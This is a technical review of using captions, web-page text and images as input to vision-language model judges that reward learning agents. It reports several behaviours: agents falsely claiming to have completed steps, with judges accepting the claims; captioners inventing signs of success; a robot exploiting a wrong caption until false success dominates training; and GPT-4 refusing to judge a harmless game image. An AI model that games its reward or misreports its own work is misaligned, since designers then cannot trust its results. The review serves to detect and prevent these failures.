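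Once trained, a specialised captioner can be cheap to run. Leng and colleagues estimate that FLORA divides and captions an hour of video for about $0.72, compared with $88.49 for GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting. The estimate assumes a price for computing time and excludes the costs of training and human annotation. Nvidia can spread those costs over as much as 200,000 hours of video a day, which a laboratory with one robot can't do.

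### States missing from the training data

An agent in training constantly reaches new situations, and a captioner has to describe each one. Mokady and colleagues tested a version of their captioner with a frozen GPT-2. It scored 84.9 on a measure of agreement with human captions when photographs showed only kinds of objects from the training data, 66.8 when they mixed familiar and new kinds, and 49.1 when all the kinds were new. The researchers explain that the method adapts what CLIP and GPT-2 have already learned to the style of the captions and doesn't learn "new semantic entities". If CLIP misses an object, as it missed a bicycle beside a train in one example, the mapping network can't restore it.

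The captions can also be fluent but wrong. One version of the model, trained on captions from the web, described a photograph of a bedroom as "The property is on the market for £ 1", because its training data included property advertisements. In a game, a captioner might similarly describe a scene it has never encountered with a familiar sentence about an achievement, and a judge would treat that caption like any other.

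Du and colleagues' error rates don't measure how well the captioner describes beginners' mistakes, because both the training examples and the test events came from skilled play. If a beginner tries to drink a furnace, the captioner has to describe the attempt, but a skilled player would rarely provide an example of that. Liu and colleagues took examples from throughout the training of other agents, which should include more early mistakes. They found that the captioner stayed accurate on new situations, which is encouraging, but HomeGrid is a ten-by-ten grid with a short list of possible events, so most new situations combine familiar parts.

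The most direct remedy is to keep labelling while the agent trains. A person could periodically caption a sample of the agent's recent transitions, including some that earned high rewards and some in which nothing happened, and compare these captions with the model's. At half a minute each, 100 captions would take about 50 minutes, and they could also be added to the training data.

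## How good are descriptions written by a general vision-language model?

A general vision-language model can describe an environment without training on labelled examples of it. This makes it the obvious source of captions when there is no simulator state to read and nobody has time to label events. The model captions an image, and a language model judges the state from the caption alone. The designer can store the captions, check them by hand, and replace either model without changing the other.

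The designer has to decide whether the model should describe each state separately or describe how two states differ. Separate captions can be reused, so a judge can compare any of the 499,500 possible pairs of 1,000 states using only 1,000 captions, whereas describing differences takes a new model call for every pair. But separately written captions may cover different details. If one mentions a key and the other describes the wallpaper, the judge can't tell whether the second scene has no key or the model left it out. The designer must also decide whether to tell the model what the task is.

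### Captions of web pages and phone screens

*Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of judging whether an agent had carried out an instruction on a website or phone, such as finding the cost of a cancelled order. In one, GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, looked at the final screenshot. In the other, a captioner described the screenshot to a text-only judge. Both judges also received the instruction and a list of the agent's actions.

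The open vision-language models of the time were poor at describing screenshots in detail, so the researchers fine-tuned one of them, Qwen-VL-chat, on descriptions of 1,263 screenshots. GPT-4V wrote the descriptions, and the researchers corrected or removed any with obvious errors. To reduce invented details, they also gave the fine-tuned model the output of text-recognition software.

They did not show the captioner the user's instruction because, when they did, it more often described things that would have been relevant to the task but were not on the screen. For example, a captioner that knows the user wants to cancel an order might describe a confirmation message that isn't there. These errors are especially harmful because they tend to make a failure look like a success.

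The table shows how often each judge was right. For websites, the researchers compared the judges with hand-written tests for the 812 tasks of WebArena, a collection of working websites built for testing agents. For phones, they used human judgments of 120 Android tasks, each attempted by three agents and a person.

| Judge | Websites | Android phones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, from the screenshot | 80.6% | 90.6% |
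| Qwen-VL-chat, from the screenshot | 68.0% | 70.2% |
| Mixtral, from captions | 74.4% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4, from captions | 82.1% | 89.8% |

The best caption-based judge did about as well as GPT-4V did from the screenshot, with a difference of about 12 of the 812 website tasks. Judgments were much worse when Qwen-VL-chat made them itself than when it captioned the screen for another model, which suggests that a weak model can describe a screen well enough for a stronger one to judge it. However, the captioner was also fine-tuned and given text recognised in the screenshot, and nearly half of its training screenshots came from the same collection of recordings as the Android test tasks.

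The website figures are less impressive than they look, because the agent completed only about 15% of the tasks. A judge that always answered "failure" would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than any of the four judges, but useless for training because it would never give a reward. When successes are rare, a designer needs to know what share of the judge's "success" verdicts are correct.

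Pan and colleagues also examined 30 wrong verdicts from each judge on the website tasks. Captions that had lost critical information accounted for about 10% of the errors (roughly three of 30), and GPT-4V's misreading of screenshots for about 5% (one or two of 30). Faulty reasoning was far more common, at about 50% for GPT-4 and GPT-4V and 70% for Mixtral. Better captions alone would therefore have helped little. As judges improve at reasoning, missing information should account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

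In one caption error, the captioner left out the driving time shown on a map page and labelled the public transport time as the driving time. GPT-4V avoided this mistake when given the page directly. Captions also made some records of actions meaningless, because an agent may tap a point given by coordinates, and a judge that has only a description of the screen cannot identify what was at that point.

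For iPhone tasks, Pan and colleagues judged each action instead of the whole attempt. The judge read separate captions of the screen before and after the action, then classified the action as reaching the goal, moving towards it, moving away from it, or unclear. People agreed with 43 of 50 verdicts. The researchers then trained the agent to imitate only the actions the judge approved. The number of completed tasks rose from 8 to 14 out of 52, compared with 11 when the agent imitated all its own actions. In a larger Android experiment, the number rose from 15 to 26 out of 96, compared with about 19 without the judge.

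### Does a web page's built-in text work better?

On the web, the judge can read text that the page already contains. Browsers turn a page's code into an accessibility tree, a structured list of its headings, links, buttons and other text. Screen readers use this tree to describe the page to blind users. The tree can include details that a screenshot doesn't show, but it leaves out most of the page's appearance.

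*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of input on 1,302 attempts at web tasks by four agents. Six experts labelled each attempt as a success or a failure. The official hand-written tests passed only 56% of the attempts that the experts labelled successes. One test required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence containing it. Some of the website "errors" that Pan and colleagues counted were therefore probably correct verdicts.

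The researchers mainly measured precision, the share of attempts the judge marked as successes that really were successes. If a judge's verdicts become rewards, a precision of 70% means that 30% of the rewards go to failed attempts. The researchers also measured recall, the share of real successes that the judge recognised.

AgentRewardBench repeated Pan's comparison of captions and screenshots with a newer model, GPT-4o, as both captioner and judge. Overall precision was 67.7% with captions and 67.6% with screenshots, and recall was also nearly the same. The results varied more by kind of task. On tasks designed to require visual reasoning, such as buying the television with the widest bezel, precision was 56.0% with captions and 61.2% with screenshots. On a set of complex office tasks, it was 66.7% with captions and 59.3% with screenshots, but this difference is less certain because agents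 rarely succeeded at these tasks.

Lù and colleagues also built a simpler judge that needs no captioner. Its input is the agent's actions and stated reasoning, plus either a screenshot or the accessibility tree of the final page.

| Judge | Precision, tree | Precision, screenshot | Recall, tree | Recall, screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 69.4% | 81.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 68.1% | 83.1% | 80.3% |
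| GPT-4o mini | 61.5% | 64.5% | 86.1% | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 64.5% | 89.8% | 86.1% |

All four models recognised more successes with the tree than with the screenshot, and only GPT-4o mini lost much precision. The built-in text was therefore at least as useful as the screenshot for most of these judges, and nobody has to write it.

GPT-4o mini still had a precision of 60.7% when it was given neither the tree nor the screenshot, and giving it both raised this only to 62.1%. The judge was apparently relying mostly on the agent's own account of what it had done. The researchers found several cases of this among GPT-4o's errors too. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column, but it opened one in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this. Another agent wrote that it had applied a search filter when it hadn't, and the judge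 repeated the claim. Anyone who adds captions to a judge's prompt should therefore also test the judge without them, to see whether the captions affect its verdicts.

In a method called NNetNav, a language model compares successive accessibility trees and summarises what changed, and a judge reads the summaries. On the same benchmark, this method had a precision of 52.5% with Llama 3.3 as the judge, compared with 67.7% when Llama 3.3 read only the final tree. The two judges also used different prompts and rating scales, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap. Still, a list of changes can fail to show that a task is unfinished. In one attempt that a judge wrongly accepted, the agent found the right cereal and added it to the cart, but never bought it. Every change was useful, and the missing purchase would not appear as a change.

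Accessibility trees can also be too long for a judge to read in full. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests judges that can operate the environment themselves after the agent has finished. Its prompt includes a warning that the tree may be cut off, a description of the marker that shows this, and an instruction not to assume anything about the rest. These judges can look up the missing part, unlike a judge that only reads stored captions. The software should at least mark the cut so that the judge doesn't mistake missing text for a missing object.

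### Describing two images together

A robot's camera image comes with no text description. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked a vision-language model to describe two images from a robot task and compare how well each one achieved the goal. A second prompt gave the model only this written comparison and asked for a preference label. A text-only judge could have done the second step, but they used the same model for both. They discarded pairs in which the model found no clear difference.

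The researchers preferred images to captions of single states because cloth and rope are hard to describe accurately in words. Their labels also come from words, but the method can work because a comparison needs much less detail than a full description. For example, "The cloth in the second image is closer to a diagonal fold" is enough for a label, even though it doesn't give the position of any corner.

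They tested the method on seven simulated tasks:

- balancing a pole on a moving cart
- opening a drawer
- pushing a ball into a goal
- sweeping a cube into a hole
- folding a cloth diagonally
- straightening a rope
- moving a glass of water without spilling any

Only the sentence describing the goal changed from task to task. The resulting agents outperformed those trained with other methods that used the same information, including one in which the model gave each image a score. On six of the seven tasks, they did at least as well as agents trained on labels from the environment's true reward. The exception was folding cloth, for which the researchers also switched from Gemini Pro to GPT-4V because Gemini Pro performed poorly.

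In a further test on four of the tasks, the model gave its label without first writing a comparison, and success fell on three of them. Writing the comparison therefore seems to help, but perhaps only because it makes the model reason before it answers. A test that let the model reason with the images still in view would show whether the separate text-only step adds anything.

The labels were right more often than wrong on every task, but they were less accurate the closer the two images were in progress towards the goal. This could matter most late in training, when the agent's attempts become more alike.

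For the drawer, ball and cube tasks, Wang and colleagues also made the robot invisible in the images to focus the model on the object. This is sensible when the goal concerns only the object's position. But the model then can't describe whether the gripper is touching or holding anything, so the method would need the full image for a task such as picking up a cup.

*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extends the two-step prompt from single images to short recordings. The researchers gave Gemini the first, middle and last frames of each recording. They collected 10,000 comparisons for each of four simulated tasks and trained the policy directly on the labels, without a reward model.

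| Task | Labels correct | Pairs labelled equal | Success with Gemini's labels | Success with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 70% | 3% | 84.9% | 87.0% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 69% | 11% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| Slide a plate into a goal | 81% | 36% | 58.7% | 57.0% |
| Open a safe door | 70% | 10% | 70.9% | 85.0% |

Wrong labels did little harm in the drawer-opening task but much more in sweeping and opening the safe, although the labels for all three were about equally accurate. The share of correct labels is therefore a poor predictor of how well the agent will learn. Which pairs the model gets wrong probably matters too. Accuracy was higher on the plate task, perhaps partly because the model called difficult pairs equal more often. Leaving out the equal pairs improved the success rate on all four tasks by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points, though most of these gains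 were within the variation between runs.

### Should the describer know the task?

Pan and colleagues did not give their captioner the task, while Wang and colleagues gave it to their model. Both choices may have been right. Pan's judge decided whether a single attempt had succeeded, so a description of success that did not happen could lead directly to a false positive reward. In a comparison, the same bias may affect the descriptions of both images and partly cancel out. Pan's captioner was also a small model from 2023, and current models may make this error less often. Pan and colleagues mention the error but did not measure how often it occurred, so a designer should test for it in the model they plan to use.

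If the prompt hides the task, the captioner may leave out details that matter. In a cluttered room, it may describe the furniture but not a small key on the floor. A compromise is to ask for the relevant facts without revealing which answer is desirable. The prompt could be "State whether the door is open or shut, and what the agent is holding" instead of "Check whether the agent has opened the door".

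In the CaptionQA benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that giving models a long list of topics to cover usually made their captions worse, but the harm varied by type of image. The list reduced GPT-5's score from 90.8% to 72.4% on documents, but only from 86.8% to 85.1% on embodied scenes, which are images from robots and from cameras worn by people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained about 3 points on embodied scenes. Each list covered everything that might matter in a whole domain, so a request for three or four facts might work better.

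### How much of an image does a caption keep?

In CaptionQA, captions lost the most information on embodied scenes. GPT-5 lost 13.8 points on them, compared with 11.3 on everyday photographs, 6.7 on documents and 5.0 on shopping pages. The six other models in this comparison also lost the most on embodied scenes, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 losing 29.1 points. Shopping pages and documents consist largely of printed text and things with familiar names, which are easy to put into a caption. This may be why captions worked so well for Pan's web agents, and it suggests that captioning is harder for robots.

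Captions of embodied scenes preserved the general activity better than the physical details. Across 24 models, the average score was about 83% on questions about the activity, but about 60% on object properties, 55% on how an object could be used and 48% on depth. Many of these models are weaker than the best current ones, so the order of the question types is more informative than the exact scores. Asking for a detailed caption instead of a very short one also helped less on embodied scenes than on documents. Yang and colleagues conclude that the longer captions still lacked the necessary information.

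A single score doesn't show whether a caption left a fact out or got it wrong. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *CAPEval*, measured the two separately. People wrote detailed descriptions of 300 images, and the researchers turned these into checklists with about 50 facts per image. A language model then compared each caption with the checklist and marked every fact as correct, wrong or not mentioned. The two measures are

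coverage = (correct + wrong) / all facts on the checklist

precision = correct / (correct + wrong)

Coverage therefore counts every fact the caption addresses, including facts it states incorrectly. Multiplying coverage by precision gives the approximate share of all facts that the caption gets right. The table shows the results for four of the 14 captioners tested.

| Captioner | Coverage | Precision | Facts right | Facts wrong | Facts missing |
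|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.2% | 82.5% | 66.2% | 14.0% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8% | 79.0% | 57.5% | 15.3% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.5% | 86.1% | 59.0% | 9.5% | 31.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 41.2% | 50.4% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 58.8% |

GPT-5.5 has higher coverage than Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, but only because it gets more facts wrong. Suppose that a preference label depends on one such fact in each of two images, and that errors are independent. Both captions would be right in about a third of pairs with either model, but at least one would be wrong in 28% of pairs with GPT-5.5 and 18% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Since wrong facts harm labels more than missing ones do, Qwen3-VL-32B would be the better captioner for this purpose.

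Precision covers only facts on the checklist, so a caption can invent a key without lowering its score if no item concerns keys. Pan and colleagues hid the user's instruction because of this kind of error. A designer's own test should therefore include scenes in which the key, the confirmation message or the finished product is absent. CaptionQA includes questions about absent and ambiguous objects in everyday photographs. Captions scored about 85% on these questions, but the captioners had no task that might have led them to describe something that wasn't there.

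The researchers also trained other models on captions from ten of the captioners. Coverage better predicted how well the trained models understood images, while precision better predicted how well they generated them. Ten captioners are too few to establish much more than this pattern, and the analysis included no agents or rewards.

### Which omissions matter most for control?

An agent learning to grasp a cup needs to know whether its gripper is one centimetre from the cup or three, a difference that rarely matters in ordinary captions. Four kinds of detail are important for such tasks but easily lost in a caption.

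In CaptionQA, captions of everyday photographs scored only about 45% on questions about distance. "The gripper is near the cup" may be true at ten centimetres and at one, so every state in between gets the same caption. The agent then receives no reward for the last part of its approach, where it needs the most guidance. A description of two images together can state in which one the gripper is closer without measuring either distance, but evidence from Wang and colleagues suggests that such comparisons become unreliable when the images are similar.

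**Contact.** A gripper that surrounds a cup without touching it can look almost the same as one that holds it, and the gripper often hides the point of contact. In that case, even a perfect captioner can't tell from one image whether the gripper is touching the cup. A captioner may also guess wrong in the agent's favour, as with the earlier "partially inserted" peg. CaptionQA groups contact with other physical details of embodied scenes, such as the state and orientation of objects. The text-only model marked 37% of the questions in this group as unanswerable from the captions.

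Captions of everyday photographs scored about 52% on questions about orientation. A caption is likely to name a plug and a socket but may omit that the plug is upside down. Captions can also omit simple states. One CaptionQA question asked whether the canopy over a scooter was open or closed, and none of the models' captions led to the right answer. A task such as "open the door" depends on this kind of fact.

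A task can depend on how many of an item the agent has, as with the wood for Crafter's table. CaptionQA groups counts with colour, size, material and similar properties in everyday photographs. Captions scored 69% on this group, and the text-only model judged about a third of the questions unanswerable from the captions.

Some of these details can come from the robot's sensors instead of the image. A robot usually measures the position and opening of its gripper, and some grippers have touch sensors. A template can add those readings to the vision-language model's description, so the judge receives "The gripper is closed and detects contact" along with a description of the scene.

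## When should the judge look at the image instead of reading a caption?

A vision-language model that can describe an image can also compare two images directly. Nobody then has to decide in advance which facts to put into words. But the judge has to find the relevant details in the images itself, and the designer can't check which details it found unless it also writes an explanation.

### SENSEI: Motif without messages

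Sancaktar and colleagues built SENSEI to use Motif's method in environments that print no text. In the first phase of training, an agent explores and stores images, GPT-4 compares pairs of them, and a reward model learns from the answers to score a single image. The researchers ask GPT-4 which image is more interesting, because the agent is preparing for tasks it hasn't been given yet. In the second phase, an agent explores with this score as a reward and learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. The world model also learns to predict the score, so the agent can rate imagined situations without producing images of them.

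Motif limited repetition by counting messages. Counting works poorly for images, since two images of the same situation often differ in some small way. SENSEI instead trains eight networks to predict the next state and measures how much they disagree, which they do most in unfamiliar situations. The agent's reward is

reward = a · interest + b · disagreement

where the two weights depend on the situation. In one task, a is 1 and b is 0.1 until the interest score reaches the top tenth of recent scores, so the agent heads for something interesting, such as a key. Above that threshold, a falls to 0.3 and b rises to 1, so the agent tries new actions there, such as picking up the key. Without the disagreement term, an agent that had to open a chest often carried the key to it and then hovered beside it. Each step next to the chest earned a high score, while opening it would have ended the episode.

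In their 2024 comparison of reward methods, Klissarov and colleagues tried another replacement for counting. They had the judge compare sequences of NetHack observations and told it to avoid repetitive ones. This worked about as well as counting, but only when the judge kept labelling the agent's latest behaviour and the reward model also received the history. A similar prompt might work for video.

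Sancaktar and colleagues tested SENSEI in two MiniHack levels and in Robodesk. In the MiniHack levels, the agent has to find a key and then open a locked door or a chest. In Robodesk, a simulated arm faces a desk with buttons, a drawer, a sliding cabinet, blocks and a ball. SENSEI's agents used the key and completed the MiniHack levels more often than agents trained with Plan2Explore, which rewards disagreement alone. In Robodesk, they interacted more with most of the objects. Agents that started from SENSEI's world model also learned the two MiniHack tasks faster than agents that started from Plan2Explore's world model or from scratch.

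### What SENSEI needs in place of captions

SENSEI needs a description of the environment. For Robodesk, the researchers' prompt listed signs of interesting behaviour, such as holding an object, pushing a button or opening the drawer, which comes close to listing the tasks. But the agent interacted with the objects about as often when GPT-4o wrote its own description from a single image.

The initial dataset is harder to replace, because a judge can't train an agent to pursue something that never appears in the stored images. Plan2Explore collected the data over 500,000 steps in MiniHack and a million in Robodesk, where it mostly stretched the arm, sometimes moving the cabinet or knocking a block off the table. Agents trained on this data concentrated on the cabinet and that block, even when the labels came from a hand-written program instead of GPT-4. Agents trained on a richer dataset,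 collected by an explorer with access to the objects' positions, made more use of the ball, the drawer and the other block.

The Robodesk experiment also relied on the simulator to choose which pairs GPT-4 would label. The researchers used the same program, which reads the simulator's internal state, to select pairs that contrasted interesting with uninteresting behaviour. They expect that a larger number of random pairs would make this step unnecessary, but they used it for the published results.

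Images can also hide differences between states. A MiniHack image shows the area around the character but not what the character carries, so it can look the same whether or not the character has the key. The researchers therefore added a sentence about the inventory to the prompt and gave the reward model and the agent a yes-or-no signal with the same information. In Robodesk, the arm can block an object from view, so GPT-4 judged each pair from two camera angles. The two answers agreed for 69.7% of the pairs, and the researchers discarded the rest. A different version of GPT-4 labelled each view, which may explain some of the disagreement.

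GPT-4 sometimes refused to judge images of the default MiniHack character, perhaps because the character's horned helmet looked demonic, so the researchers replaced the character with a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt. They also removed the entrance staircases from the images because GPT-4 sometimes mistook them for exits.

### Four domains, two kinds of input

In a 2024 comparison, Klissarov and colleagues used Llama 3 to judge text observations from web tasks, Wordle and NetHack, and PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, to judge images of a simulated robot arm. Only preference labels worked in every environment. Asking for a numerical score worked nearly as well on the web tasks, which are short, but much worse in NetHack.

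Reward code depended heavily on what else the language model received. The table shows success rates on the robot tasks.

| Source of the reward | Input | Extra help | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by GPT-4o | images | none | 0% |
| Code by GPT-4o | images | expert demonstration | 79% |
| Code by Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | robot's measurements | none | 0% |
| Code by Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | robot's measurements | background knowledge | 10% |
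| Code by GPT-4o | robot's measurements | none | 5% |
| Code by GPT-4o | robot's measurements | background knowledge | 76% |
| Preference labels by PaliGemma | images | none | 72% |

The three best results are within one another's margins of error. Code can therefore match preference labels, but here it needed a stronger model and either a demonstration or knowledge of how the environment works.

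These experiments show that preference labels can work with either text or images, but not which is better, because the environment, judge and prompt changed along with the input. Llama 3 compared two texts directly, while PaliGemma answered separately whether each image satisfied the task. A fair test would give one model the same pairs of states, once as text and once as images. Lù and colleagues did this for web pages with GPT-4o, and the two inputs led to almost the same precision.

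On a robot task of sweeping an object into a hole, agents trained with PaliGemma's labels succeeded only 15% of the time. The researchers then trained PaliGemma on about 100 images of the task captioned by GPT-4o, and the agents' results improved greatly. The captions taught the judge to recognise what was in the images, but it still looked at images when it labelled the pairs. A designer with time to write or check a hundred captions could therefore use them to improve an image judge instead of training a separate captioner.

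Llama 3's labels became almost useless when the researchers changed the meaning of the colours in Wordle, but adding hints about the new rules to the prompt restored them. This fix was easier because the judge could already read the observation and lacked only a rule. A prompt is less likely to help a model that can't recognise the objects in an image.

### Mislabelled pairs

A judge can still give wrong labels when it looks at images without a captioner. *GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) reduces the effect of these errors by comparing a few images many times. It uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to compare images from the agent's latest attempt with the best image so far, and adds any that Gemini prefers to a list of up to ten candidates. Gemini then repeatedly compares pairs of candidates, and each answer updates their Elo ratings. The agent's reward depends on how similar its current image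 is to the top-rated candidate, as measured by a network trained on unlabelled images.

If two images have ratings e1 and e2, the expected score of the first is

E1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((e2 − e1)/400))

and after each comparison its rating changes by 32 × (result − E1). With ordinary chess scoring, the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Suppose that the judge prefers the better image 70% of the time. The ratings then settle about 147 points apart, where the expected score is 0.7. A single wrong answer takes about 22 points from the better image and gives them to the other, so the better image still leads by about 102.

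Repeating the question protects against mistakes that vary from one comparison to the next. If the judge always prefers a gripper that hovers in front of the drawer to one that holds the handle, asking again only makes the wrong ranking more certain.

At the same query rate, GoalLadder's agents succeeded about 95% of the time on two simple control tasks and five robot tasks, compared with about 45% for Wang and colleagues' RL-VLM-F. The two methods also turn labels into rewards differently, so the Elo ratings may explain only part of the gap.

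A judge can also rate one attempt at a time. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* that a model asked to compare two equally bad attempts may invent a difference. Their system, ERL-VLM, uses Gemini 1.5 Pro to give each image or sequence a rating such as "bad", "average" or "good".

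The ratings were noisy as well. On recordings of expert robot play, the judge's "good" and "bad" ratings matched actual success 90% of the time for sweeping an object into a hole, but only 65% for opening a drawer and 67% for pushing a ball into a goal. The judge could also rate the same image differently each time, even with settings meant to prevent random variation. Offering more rating levels didn't help. With four levels for the drawer task, the judge sometimes rated a fully successful state "very bad".

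Early in training, nearly every attempt is bad, so a reward model can fit most ratings by predicting "bad" every time. Luu and colleagues countered this by including examples of every rating in each training batch. They also replaced the cross-entropy loss with one that is less sensitive to wrong labels, which brought the largest improvement.

It isn't clear whether ratings or comparisons are better. ERL-VLM, which uses ratings, outperformed RL-VLM-F, which uses comparisons, in most of its own tests. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) found the reverse on seven robot tasks, with average success rates of 37.0% for ERL-VLM and 56.8% for RL-VLM-F.

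### What a single frame hides

A still image of a ball near a goal doesn't show whether the ball is rolling towards it. Zakharov and Whiteson therefore restrict GoalLadder to goals that one image can represent, such as an open drawer.

Some household tasks in the ERL-VLM experiments don't meet that condition. In one, a robot holding an egg has to put it in the fridge, close the door, wait, take the egg out and close the door again. The robot ends up holding an egg beside a closed fridge, which may be how it started. Luu and colleagues therefore gave the judge a sequence of images and the robot's actions, and asked it to describe the change at each step and then rate the steps from that description. This kind of image judge writes its own transition captions, so it can make the same mistakes as a separate captioner.

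In one example, the robot had to pick up a mug from a coffee maker. For eight moves in a row, Gemini wrote that the robot moved forward and that the view showed more of the counter and the coffee maker. It rated all eight "bad", although they brought the robot to the mug. It gave better ratings only to the last two steps, looking down and picking up the mug. This is partly because the prompt defined "bad" as "The task is not completed."

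Ni and colleagues ran the most direct test of single images against sequences. On ten simulated robot tasks, they measured how often a vision-language model preferred the option with more progress.

| Judge's input | Right | Wrong | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single images | 41.6% | 15.6% | 42.8% |
| Videos | 51.5% | 15.0% | 33.5% |

Compared with single images, videos mainly helped the judge reach a decision more often. When it did choose, it was right 77% of the time with videos and 73% with single images. The share of pairs it labeled wrong barely changed and stayed at about one in seven.

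The researchers also reduced the number of video frames to save money, so a comparison used only about eight images in total. A brief event, such as a gripper losing and recovering its hold, could easily fall between two frames. The researchers also gave the judge an image of the finished task, which a designer may not have for a new task.

CoRe and, in its robot-arm experiments, ERL-VLM removed the robot from the images shown to the judge, as Wang and colleagues had done. GoalLadder kept the robot in the images, which lets the judge reward a gripper for approaching the drawer before the drawer moves.

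### Cost per query

Ni and colleagues compared the cost of three image-based methods. The label counts are for each of seven robot-arm tasks, and the cost and time are averages over all ten tasks.

| Method | Labels | Cost of queries | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, RL-VLM-F | 5,000 | $0.79 | 6.7 hours |
| Luu and colleagues, ERL-VLM | 4,900 | $0.55 | 5.8 hours |
| Ni and colleagues, CoRe | 500 | $0.37 | 2.2 hours |

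Averaged over the ten tasks, a CoRe label cost about 0.09 cents and an RL-VLM-F label about 0.02 cents, but CoRe was cheaper overall because it needed about a tenth as many labels. These amounts are small enough that the choice between text and images for a single robot task need not depend on the cost of the judge.

Cost matters more with a larger model and more pairs. In 2024 prices, Sancaktar and colleagues paid $0.002 for each pair labelled by GPT-4o and $0.004 for each labelled by GPT-4 Turbo. Labelling 200,000 Robodesk pairs from both camera angles would cost about $1,200. They labelled the pairs from one camera angle in about 40 minutes by running 200 processes in parallel.

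Reusing captions takes less compute than reusing images, and not only because messages repeat, as in ONI. If the designer changes the instruction, a text judge can reread the stored captions, while an image judge has to process all the images again. For a project that trains many skills in one environment, this saving could offset the compute used for captioning.

### Giving the judge both

CoRe adds a reward written as code, which uses exact quantities such as an object's position, to the output of a reward model trained on the judge's labels for videos. In Ni and colleagues' tests on seven robot-arm tasks, the code alone led to an average success rate of 83%, the image-based reward alone to 59%, and the two together to 99%. On the three tasks with cloth, rope and water, the image-based reward did better than the code, and the combination again did best.

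These results fit the idea that a few numbers can describe a peg and a hole well but a crumpled cloth badly. They are only indirect evidence about what a judge should read, because the numbers went into the code, not the judge's prompt. The code depended partly on the images too, since the researchers chose the version that agreed best with the judge's labels.

*PRIMT* (2025) combines judgments based on text with judgments based on video. This helps most when the two kinds of judgment are wrong on different pairs. If a text judge and a video judge are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs, and 94% of those agreed labels are right. But if the gripper hides the object from the camera and the captioner has only that camera's image, both judges are likely to be wrong together, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that the label is right.

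A simpler method is to put a caption next to the image in one prompt, as SENSEI did for the inventory. The clearest evidence that this can help comes from *Gym-V*, where captions helped the policy in all four environments tested. Fixed rules determined the rewards, so no judge was involved, but the policy was a vision-language model, which can also serve as a judge. A model that overlooks a fact in an image when choosing an action may also overlook it when comparing two states.

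The finding applies only partly to judges. The policy trained on images with captions and could learn how to use them, while a judge usually has no such training. A policy also needs more information than a judge, because it has to find a good action rather than just recognise the better of two outcomes.

Adding text can make a judge slightly worse. In web tests by Lù and colleagues, GPT-4o mini had slightly lower precision with both the screenshot and the page's text than with the screenshot alone. In *Gym-V*, removing a game's rules could prevent learning. This suggests that an image judge may benefit more from an explanation of the environment than from a longer description of each image.

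### Conditions that favour each input

Text is the better choice when software can report the deciding fact exactly, especially if the image doesn't show it. Examples are a key in an inventory, a touch sensor's reading or the number of steps since an event. Text also suits web pages and games whose observations are already text, where using an image would only add the step of reading the text from it.

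Images work better than captions when the outcome depends on a shape or arrangement that is hard to describe, or when nobody knows in advance which details will matter. For example, a designer who wants an agent to explore a desk can't list every interesting arrangement of the objects on it. If the order of events or the direction of movement matters, the judge needs a sequence of images, or one image with a text record of what came before.

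A captioner that receives only the same image as the judge is useful only if reusing its text takes less compute than reusing the image, or if the judge reasons better from text than from pixels. Whether it reasons better from text depends strongly on the model. Given only images, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 73.1 across the ten task categories in *Gym-V* and GPT-5.2 averaged 29.8, although these scores reflect reasoning as well as vision.

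A designer can settle the question for a particular judge by testing it on a few hundred pairs of states where the better one is known. The same model should label each pair from captions, from images and from both, and the designer should count right, wrong and undecided answers separately. The set should include many pairs in which both states are close to success and differ in only one important detail, because a judge that can tell an empty desk from a finished task may still fail to tell a loose grip from a firm one.

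## What happens when an agent is trained against incomplete or wrong captions?

Tests of a caption source usually measure its accuracy on stored observations. During training, the agent repeats whatever earns a reward, which changes the observations the source has to describe. If a caption makes a state sound better than it is, the agent tends to visit that state more often, so an error that was rare in the test can become common.

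### How a rare error takes over

Suppose a robot is learning to put a plug into a socket, and the judge gives a reward of 1 whenever the plug is in the socket according to the final caption of an attempt. In 99% of early attempts, the robot tries to insert the plug and succeeds half the time, and the caption is accurate either way. In the other 1%, it holds the plug just in front of the socket, which looks like success from the camera's position, so the plug is always described as inserted.

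Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the share of each behaviour by its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Holding the plug in front of the socket earns 1 and trying to insert it earns 0.5, so the ratio of holding to trying doubles every round. It starts at 1 to 99 and reaches 1,024 to 99 after ten rounds.

| Rounds of training | Attempts that only hold the plug | Accurate captions | Average reward | Real successes |
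|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% | 0.51 | 49.5% |
| 4 | 14% | 86% | 0.57 | 43% |
| 7 | 56% | 44% | 0.78 | 22% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% | 0.96 | 4% |

The caption source makes the same mistake throughout, but its accuracy falls from 99% to 9%. The average reward rises in every round, so a designer who watches only the reward would think the robot was improving.

This outcome occurs only if the robot gets no better at inserting the plug. If it learned to succeed every time before the other behaviour spread, both behaviours would earn a reward of 1 and the error would stop growing. Difficult tasks are more vulnerable to this error because a false success is much easier to achieve on them than a real one.

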